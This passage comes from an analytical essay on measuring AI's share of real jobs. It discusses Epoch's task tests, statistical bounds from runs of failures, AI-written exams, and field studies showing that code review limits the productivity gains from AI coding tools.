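The experiment with Fable 5 supports this well. The evidence from the newer models is weaker, because the task asked for a novel technique, so a model that recognised SDPO had a reason not to copy it in full. Researchers constantly have to judge whether a negative result is more likely to come from a bad idea or a mistake in the code, and whether to continue. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work. *InnovatorBench*, which tested models of the GPT-5 generation, had found similar weaknesses. Those models showed promise in research that mainly required programming, but they were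 impatient, managed computing resources poorly and relied too much on standard templates.

Memorisation also limits how long a test like this stays useful. Once a model has learned from the paper, the test no longer measures whether that model can innovate, so Epoch will need a new paper for almost every generation of models.

### Breadth or judgement

Models did well on a basic chart, worse on a graphic in the house style, and badly on a research project. The later tasks are broader, but they also require more judgement, so either could explain the decline. Since breadth includes judgement calls, it is more useful to compare their effect with the effects of the other parts of breadth, such as the number of applications and sources.

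The table sorts four results by these two properties. AutomationBench is Zapier's test with simulated office applications, where a program can check the final state.

| | Clear requirements | Somebody must decide what is good |
|---|---|---|
| Few applications and sources | Basic chart: acceptable most of the time | Graphic in Epoch's style: cluttered |
| Many applications or stages | AutomationBench: best models complete 39–68%, depending on the area | InnovationEval: 15% of the human method's gain |

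The top row is the most informative, because Fable 5.1 did both tasks and both deliverables are charts. The model could make a basic chart but could not decide what to leave out of a more demanding one, so judgement seems to be difficult even when a task involves little else. The left column suggests that working across many applications is also difficult, since the best models still fail a large share of AutomationBench tasks that have a definite right answer. However, the two results in that column come from different models and measures of success, and AutomationBench's designers added traps. The comparison could change if the chart task had traps as well.

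A video game also lets researchers vary the difficulty of decisions while keeping nearly everything else the same. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game about building a deck of cards, an agent has to play for a long time and click on the right things. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. The applications and sources of information are the same at both levels, so harder decisions alone can make a strong model perform far worse than skilled people. However, each run of the game ends in a clear win or loss, while a designer who has made a cluttered graphic gets no such signal.

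Judgement may also be too broad a category. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research ideas in political economy with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The models at Epoch did nearly the opposite, proposing promising directions but struggling to design usable experiments.

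Differences in standards and fields partly explain this contrast. A direction can be promising without being better than a leading scholar's, and a study that looks good on paper may fail when somebody runs it, as Astra's pilot did. Still, a model that is good at one kind of research decision is evidently not always good at another. Weak judgement may not be a lasting barrier, though. According to an analysis cited by Hall and Myers, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a baseline set by human experts.

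A finer list of tasks would make these differences easier to study. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks. It splits a task in two whenever AI seems likely to automate the parts at very different times, and goes into more detail where the work requires taste, such as deciding whether to use a training recipe on a larger scale. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. A rating of 4 means that AI completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result, a stage that a pass-or-fail score doesn't capture. The ratings are subjective, but testers could use the list to find tasks that need similar tools and differ mainly in how much taste they require.

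A more direct method is to vary the two properties separately within one task. A tester could make four versions of the chart task. The data would be either in one file or scattered across five applications, and the instructions would either specify the chart exactly or ask only for a graphic that conveys the main finding. If success falls when the data is scattered but the instructions are exact, then the number of applications is a problem in itself, and if it falls when the data is in one file but the instructions are open, then the need for judgement is a problem in itself. The version with both changes would show whether each problem makes the other worse.

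This would take about 320 attempts per model, compared with eleven in Epoch's October test. The tester needs about eighty attempts at each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%.

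## From a few tasks to a whole job

AI failed all three of Ho's tasks and all eleven in Epoch's later test. It is harder to say how much of a whole job AI could do, because that depends on how the tasks were chosen and what else the job involves.

### What a run of failures can rule out

The reasoning about Epoch's eleven failures works for any number of tasks. If a tester draws *n* tasks from a job at random and AI fails them all, the upper bound on the share *q* that AI can do is the value that gives such a run a 5% chance:

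*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With three failures, this upper bound is 63%, so three failures alone would not show that AI fails at most of the job. With eleven failures, it is 24%. A tester would need 59 failures in a row to get the bound below 5%.

The formula assumes that the tester draws tasks at random and that the results are independent. Neither Ho nor Epoch chose tasks at random. Ho wanted tasks that mattered in his work and would be relatively hard for current AI, although he did not look for the hardest ones. If AI can do 90 of the 100 tasks in a job, a tester who picks three of the other ten because they look difficult will see three failures, and the 63% bound will be wrong. Ho's selection was much less skewed, but it probably made AI look worse than a random sample of his work would have.

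Epoch's set is also selective, because it leaves out the basic chart that AI had already mastered. Counting the chart as one success in twelve tasks would raise the upper bound from 24% to 34%. The tasks also come from only five areas, so they are not independent. If all the tasks in an area succeeded or failed together, the eleven failures would count as only five, and the upper bound would be 45%.

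A worker who wants a fairer sample could pick random half-hours from last month's calendar and test AI on whatever they were doing in each one. Longer tasks would come up more often, so the result would estimate the share of working time that AI could take over. Leaving out meetings because they are hard to test would bias the sample again.

Meetings may be a large part of what tests miss. On Justified Posteriors, a podcast about the economics of AI, co-host Andrey Fradkin argued that AI could write reports and make presentations without taking over the core of many office jobs, because much of that core is social coordination. His argument explains how a model could do well on GDPval and still replace few people, but it isn't evidence that AI is bad at coordination.

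Some newer tests come closer to this side of a job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. The models' responsibilities change during the day, and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 other models completed less than 20%. Fable's result is impressive, but a job consists of many days. If each day's outcome were independent, Fable would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time.

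Few tests measure how a model's work in one week affects its work in the next. The projects in AA-Briefcase last several simulated weeks, but Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, so a model's poor decision in one task doesn't affect its work two weeks later.

### When the hard part moves

Even if AI could do all three of his tasks, Ho would not expect to lose his job at once, because he would work on other things. He gives the example of Epoch's podcast, which the staff mostly prepare for by thinking of questions in advance. If Claude became better at this than they are, the hard part would become the recording, where the host has to understand the conversation and ask good follow-up questions.

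Describing the job as "writing podcast questions" would have missed this. Epoch AI's Ho warns that people who reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will manage that activity will usually expect automation too early. He adds that people often don't know a bottleneck exists until they run into it, and that AI's uneven abilities make the next one hard to guess.

The same problem arises even when the whole list of tasks is known. If a job has ten essential tasks and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each by a certain date, the chance that it masters all ten is only 35% if the outcomes are independent. But one better model can improve at all ten together, so the true figure is between 35% and 90%.

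Ho writes that the last bottlenecks "will eventually fall". He expects his daily work to look much the same for a year or two, and thinks AI will become able to do large chunks of it between 2027 and 2029. He would then spend more of his time managing several AIs, dealing with their odd weaknesses and doing work that is hard to put into a prompt. He expects AI to be able to do the whole job a few years after that.

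The reply is stronger if AI improves at many things at once. A host who moves from preparing questions to asking follow-ups gains little if the next model can do both. The work that remains also has to be worth a salary. An employer may well pay for a good interviewer, but if a bookkeeper's only remaining task is to approve one batch of payments a week, the firm will need far fewer bookkeepers.

To find out which side is right, an office could record every bottleneck, including those already solved, with the dates when it became the main obstacle and when AI got past it. If the gaps between the two dates shrink and new entries become rare, the bottlenecks are running out. If each solved task uncovers another that lasts just as long, the job will be protected for longer, as Ho's argument implies. It would also help to note what people do with the time they save. Epoch already has one entry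 for such a record, the basic chart, and it would be useful to know whether its staff now spend the saved time on harder graphics, on checking the AI's charts or on something unrelated.

### A full list of tasks for one job

Saying what share of a job AI can do requires a list of everything in the job. O*NET has such lists for about 1,000 US occupations, but they are too coarse. Its closest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does, so no test could establish whether AI had automated it.

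Epoch AI's list for AI research is much more detailed, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers work such as carrying out training runs and releasing AI systems to the public. It has three parts: monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the public service stable. Each part is divided into specific tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they arise. Epoch rates every task on the following scale.

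| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing text | The task as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Lead the work and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
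| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

With a list like this, researchers can see which parts of a job existing tests cover. For AI research, Owen and Bye point to evidence that AI can do relevant software engineering, create data sets and improve a score that somebody has defined. They built InnovationEval because they consider whole research projects an obvious gap. If someone divided Ho's job into sixty tasks, his three would make up 5% of the list.

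An average rating doesn't show how many tasks AI could take over. If AI rates 5 on thirty tasks and 1 on the other thirty, the average is 3, the same as if it rated 3 on all sixty. But the company could hand over half the tasks in the first case and none in the second. Using the share of tasks rated 5 avoids this problem, but it gives a five-minute task the same weight as one that fills a third of the week. Weighting tasks by working time would help, although the weights would change as AI took over some of them.

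The list will also go out of date. Researchers now write memos to summarise their main findings, but Epoch notes that AIs may not need to if they can share results in some other way. That task could disappear without AI ever learning to do it well. New tasks will appear, and AI may eventually do research very differently from humans. Epoch therefore intends the list to supplement benchmarks and time horizons.

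### Whether the results carry over to other workers

Ho guesses that he uses AI more than 99% of people, but he knows of far more advanced users. His extreme example is Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, whose set-up is far more elaborate than Ho's browser extension. The same model could therefore fail a task when Ho uses it and complete it when Cherny does. A beginner might get worse results than either.

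Results may also differ in other professions. In November, Mollick (2026) described trying Fable 5.2 on a range of projects in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

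Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester. That is a high standard for a course, but an investor or a paying customer would judge the work differently. He also stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business, partly because he worried it would take people's money and give them something poor in return. The test therefore covered planning the business but not running it, which would have been most of the job.

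Another of his projects shows how much feedback can matter. Mollick asked Fable for an engaging website based on a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game in which the user had to ring bells. Fable also interpreted poems without using what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He found no major errors in the final site and thought it would have taken people months to make. Epoch's test allowed one attempt and no human help, so under its rules the joyless version would have been the result.

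Mollick concludes that Fable is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Epoch's staff found that the same model did not meet their standard. Both judgements can be right, because Mollick gave the model feedback and judged the results as a professor, while Epoch judged its unaided work as an employer. Mollick also says that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

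Ho's solution is for economists, lawyers, mathematicians and people in other fields to repeat his test on their own work. If 200 people each tested three tasks, they would produce 600 verdicts. These would be worth less than 600 independent ones, because one person's three verdicts share the same standards and the same skill with AI. If the correlation between verdicts from the same person is *ρ*, the effective number is

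600 / (1 + 2*ρ*),

which is 300 when *ρ* is 0.5. With a success rate of around 30%, that gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for the whole group. For a single occupation with ten volunteers, the margin would be about 23 points, so the exercise would need many people in each field. It would also need a common record of the model, the prompt, the time spent and the reason for each verdict. Even then, volunteers would probably be more interested in AI than their colleagues, and better at using it.

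### Exams written by AI

Having AI write the tests is a cheaper way to cover many occupations. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) did this, starting with 2,058 core tasks from O*NET in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. For each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and software that a practical exam would require. The researchers kept only the tasks that a model could do remotely with text and data and no extra tools, which left 149 tasks, or 7%.

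For each task, a model wrote an exam with instructions, invented materials, an answer key and a program to score the answers. An exam for a tax preparer, for example, would have the candidate work out the tax owed and complete the forms. An exam counted as valid only if it passed several checks, including that its own answer key got full marks. Claude produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for only 16%. One of o3's rejected exams was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but it had candidates report whether their own program passed.

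Thirteen models then took the exams. The best had median scores of 76 to 79 out of 100. Models from 2024 averaged 40.5, and those from 2025 averaged 66.5. Most of this gain seems to have come from newer models submitting valid answers more often. About 34% of the older group's submissions were invalid, compared with 5% of the newer group's. GPT-4o often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. If invalid submissions counted as zero in the averages, as they did in the medians, valid submissions averaged about 62 and 70, a gain of eight points rather than 26.

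The scores also depend heavily on which model wrote the exam. For the 13 tasks where all three exam writers produced a valid exam, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler compared how the same three models did as candidates.

| Exam written by | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 67 | 63 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 56 | 43 | 51 |
| o3 | 26 | 43 | 21 | 30 |

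Only o3 had a clear advantage on its own exams, and Gemini came last even on the ones it had written, so favouritism is a smaller problem than differences in difficulty between exams. The same models averaged 68 or 30 on the same tasks depending on which model wrote the exam, so neither average measures how much of the work they could do. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because their order stayed much the same whichever model wrote the exam.

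Results for single tasks are even less reliable. Models averaged 86% on preparing and managing the budget of a distance-learning programme but 30% on doing the same for a biomass power plant. Power plants may have more complicated budgets, but each task has at most three exams, so one badly written exam could also explain the gap.

No people have taken these exams, so a score of 79 could be better or worse than a typical worker's. The researchers suggest hiring freelancers to take them, which would be fairly cheap. A harder problem is that the method leaves out 93% of tasks, often because they require tools, images or a web browser. It would have left out all three of Ho's tasks. The researchers are working on adding tools. For now, such exams could serve as a first filter for choosing which occupations to test with the slower method, in which a worker judges the result.

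### Ho's forecasts and their record so far

In February 2026, Ho forecast when AI would produce, on its first try, work he would use. For the article, a first try includes two rounds of comments from Epoch's staff.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the interactive economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the newsletter article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
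| Publish an article on both sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the economic model, Ho started from METR's time horizons. The best models had a 50% horizon of around six hours, and he expected about two doublings a year, which would bring it to about 24 hours by December. He guessed that the task would take a person several days, so success by then seemed possible but less likely than not. The trend alone was more favourable than that, because time horizons count working time and 24 hours is three eight-hour days, close to the length of the task. Ho's 10% estimate mainly reflects his other reasons for doubt, which were the unstable simulation and the bugs that only many users would find.

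Time horizons have since grown faster than Ho assumed. At METR's more recent doubling time of about 129 days, a six-hour time horizon would grow to about 43 hours in a year. Yet in October and November, when Epoch's tasks included building interactive data tools, no model met the employee standard. Those tasks differed from copying the economic model, but the results support Ho's decision to set his estimate well below what the trend implied.

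He had no trend to extend for the article and called his method "vibes-based forecasting". He saw some reasons to expect fast progress. AI writing had improved a lot in a few years, and he expected progress in coding to help with the analysis and graphs, and better learning on the job to help AI follow his preferences. He gave more weight to the reasons for slow progress, mainly that writing earns AI companies less than coding and is harder to score. For articles that need original ideas, he would choose an even later date.

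The short research reports in Epoch's later tests are the closest match to this task, and they also fell short. But Epoch gave the models no comments, while Ho's forecast allows two rounds of comments. Mollick's experience with the Auden site suggests that comments could help a current model a lot, so a pass under Ho's rules is more likely than Epoch's results alone imply.

For the publishing task, Ho considered that time horizons were much shorter for visual computer use but growing rapidly, and that AI companies had strong incentives to build agents that could do it. He thought an agent that succeeded by December might be extremely slow. He thought agents would most likely copy most of the footnotes correctly and attach the images, but miss some steps or get stuck on something trivial.

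Agents may already be faster than he expected. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a new frontier in the speed, accuracy and safety of computer use, and says it can fill out online forms and create a website. But this is the company's account of its own product, and it does not show that the model could publish Ho's article. Epoch's later tests did not include publishing, so this forecast has the least direct evidence.

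If AI does none of the three tasks by the end of December, that would show little about how good the forecasts were. Assuming the tasks are independent, Ho's probabilities imply a 77% chance of that outcome. A forecaster who gave each task a 50% chance would have put it at 12.5%, and one who gave each task 1% would have put it at 97%. Three failures would therefore be strong evidence against the first forecaster, but wouldn't show whether Ho or the second was closer. The dates by which Ho gives AI even odds of doing each task are easier to test, if somebody reruns the original three tasks every year until 2029 with the same materials and the same two rounds of comments on the article.

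## From test scores to the output of firms

An office that hands a task to AI may not produce more, because staff may spend the saved time checking its output, or the finished work may wait for a colleague who is no faster than before. Most field studies of this problem follow software developers, because code repositories record nearly every step from a line of code to a released program. AI use is more advanced in software than in most other work, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

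### From lines of code to released programs

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with internal Microsoft data on when each began using an AI tool. Many developers who seem not to use AI actually use it privately, which makes them a poor comparison group. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier.

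The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit files while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and submit a pull request. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
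| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because the average release now contains about twice as many commits as before and so may contain more improvements.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

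[*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output grows when the earlier output grows by 1%, and *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The real limit is probably higher, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

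The gains shrink further when the software reaches its users. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen more mildly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four platforms. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit.

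### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

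AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues' output in the same month to account for changes that affected everyone. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase was shared by all developers, and some of it could be due to AI, for example through automated review. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects for adoption itself, so it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

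The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. But reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8, so the team still had more bad changes to deal with. A stable share of reverts also doesn't prove that quality was stable, since developers revert a change only if they notice a problem.

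The company's number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up with the added code partly by having people read less of it, which gave them fewer chances to notice problems. Any resulting harm may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

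The tokens were fairly cheap. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If AI caused the entire increase in pull requests, each additional pull request cost about $37 in tokens. If AI caused only the 1.46-fold increase, each cost about $61. These figures exclude the cost of people's time.

He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound rather than an average for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use data on coding, project management and calendars from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains only partly carried over to the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

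The two studies differ on whether AI-written pull requests need more revision. At He's company, they took about 20% longer to get through human review but did not need more rounds. The company's heavy use of automated review may have changed what reviewers asked for, so the result from 718 firms is a better guide to what usually happens.

### Two randomised trials

Developers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and random assignment removes this problem. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach, 2026) cites METR's finding that the developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

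The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because it involved tools from early 2025. The kind of project also seems to have mattered. METR's developers worked on mature code, and at He's company, AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories but by only 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. METR's follow-up in 2026 was more favourable to AI, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without it. If they held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, the follow-up would underestimate the gain.

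The finding about beliefs has held up better. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski guessed that AI made him twice as fast at building benchmarks, but cited METR's research as a reason to doubt such guesses, including his own. The same doubt applies when firms rely on staff surveys to decide whether AI is worthwhile.

For a newer trial in March 2026, Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months, those given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

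Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents on their own. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an AI grader rated their work higher. This comparison alone does not establish that the agents caused the difference, because productive researchers may have been quicker to try them.

The trial doesn't rule out that agents help researchers finish papers. Six months is short for a research paper, and free access changed behaviour only moderately. Of the researchers who received it, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. Suppose access changed how one researcher in ten worked, and those researchers finished 50% more papers. The group's average would rise by only 5%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

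### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI more thoroughly than most companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

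*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than code written by people. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so some may have done so just as their workload grew.

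Sales and contracts are closer to business results than commits are, but a salesperson also closes more deals when demand for the product rises. Following the same person over time doesn't remove this effect. According to IT之家's *Anthropic报告* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or better business results, though it has seen no sign of falling quality. Anthropic also sells the tools in question, so a replication at another company would be valuable.

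In the study, even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. According to the Korean summary, agents wait for a person during about 80% of session time, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session delays to such waiting. Either way, people are the main cause of delay. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer, so a company has no reason to keep every agent working.

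More output can also mean more low-value output. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not otherwise have been done (Anthropic, 2025). Some of that work may be valuable, such as a test that nobody had time to write. But if people would have left the rest undone because it wasn't worth their time, counting it like any other work overstates the gain.

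### When a draft that needs repair saves time

*GDPval*'s estimate of time savings assumes that an expert either uses a deliverable as it is or does the whole task again. Many drafts fall between the two, because a person can repair them in less time than it takes to start over. Let

- *H* be the time a person needs to do the task without AI,
- *D* the person's time for instructing the AI and waiting for the draft,
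- *C* the time for checking it,
- *F* the time for repairing a draft worth keeping, and
- *r* the chance that the person rejects the draft and does the task by hand.

The expected time with AI is *D* + *C* + (1 − *r*)*F* + *rH*. This is less than *H* when

*D* + *C* < (1 − *r*)(*H* − *F*),

or, if repair is quicker than starting over,

*r* < 1 − (*D* + *C*)/(*H* − *F*).

Suppose an article takes four hours to write by hand, instructing the AI takes 15 minutes, and the writer rejects 30% of drafts.

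| Checking | Repair | Highest rejection rate that still saves time | Average result at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 67% | Saves 66 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 150 minutes | 33% | Saves 3 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 25% | Loses 9 minutes |

Long checks are a particular burden because the writer has to make them even for drafts that turn out to be unusable. The writer can reject an obviously bad draft after a minute, but loses more time on one that looks fine until somebody traces a figure back to its source, as with Astra's spoiled experiment at Epoch.

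The calculation also changes if one person requests the draft and another checks it. In the last row, if a colleague does the two hours of checking, the author saves 111 minutes per article but the office loses nine minutes overall. The author would sincerely report that AI had made him much faster. Something similar can happen with code, when the author of a pull request saves time but the reviewer gets a longer queue.

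Mistakes that the checker misses further reduce the time saved. If the AI-based articles that the writer keeps are five percentage points more likely than hand-written ones to contain an error that takes ten hours to fix, this would add an average of 21 minutes per draft in the example and reduce the saving in the first row from 66 minutes to 45.

### Why output rises less than scores

The field studies most strongly support the view that review is the bottleneck. Demirer's figures show the gains shrinking at the later stages, where people still do much of the work, and both the company in He's study and the firms in Chen and Stratton's had trouble reviewing the additional code. Substandard work contributes to the bottleneck, because reviewers who could trust nearly every change would need much less time for each. Better models could therefore relieve it even if no firm hired another reviewer.

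Slow adoption also matters, but time alone doesn't seem to be enough. At He's company, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the company took ten months to reach its target. Yet the average gain among adopters did not grow steadily; it was 1.32 times after three months and 1.27 times after six. The gain depended more on how much developers used AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Part of this difference may arise because developers with more to do have more occasions to use AI.

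Firms may also have to change how they work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Similarly, the computers firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s paid off only after the firms changed their workflows and trained their staff. A test of a single task cannot predict how long such changes take.

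The evidence on coordination is weaker. Meeting time per employee at Anthropic rose by 20% in a year, and IT之家 reports that several employees called face-to-face coordination essential. But the company also tripled in size, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, and a growing company usually needs more meetings with or without AI. None of these studies separates time spent agreeing on what to do from time spent checking the agents' work.

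### Epoch's threshold argument

Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, though it never finishes a task on its own. This does not fit the expectation of Hong and colleagues that the economic effect of AI will grow task by task, as its work on each one reaches the acceptance standard. The break-even condition explains the gains, because a draft can save time long before it is acceptable if checking and repair are quick. The acceptance standard matters most where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

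If a new model brought many tasks up to the standard at once, its users' output should jump soon after its release. Evidence on this is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches. At the company in He's study, AI users did not clearly gain more than non-users after any of three releases. But only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the comparison could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once. Even if each task crossed a sharp threshold, hundreds of tasks crossing at different times would produce a gradual rise in the firm's output.

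Passing the standard also has a limited effect on output if the task is a small part of the work. Suppose a task takes up a share *s* of the staff's time, and checking the AI's version takes a fraction *c* of the time the task used to take. If people can spend the saved time on everything else in proportion, output can grow by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *s*(1 − *c*)).

If AI takes over a task that fills a tenth of the working week, and checking its work takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, output can rise by at most about 9%. If AI took over half of the work, and checking took the same share of the old time, the maximum would be 67%. The gain would be smaller if the people whose time was saved couldn't help with the remaining tasks, for example because only senior staff may approve a release.

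Epoch's argument therefore needs a second threshold, at which the work is reliable enough that people can stop checking each piece. A model that makes an acceptable chart nine times out of ten has passed the first threshold but not the second. An office could test this by recording, for each task, when it started giving it to AI, when it stopped checking every result, and how many finished products it delivered each month. If output rises mainly after the second date, checking was limiting it.
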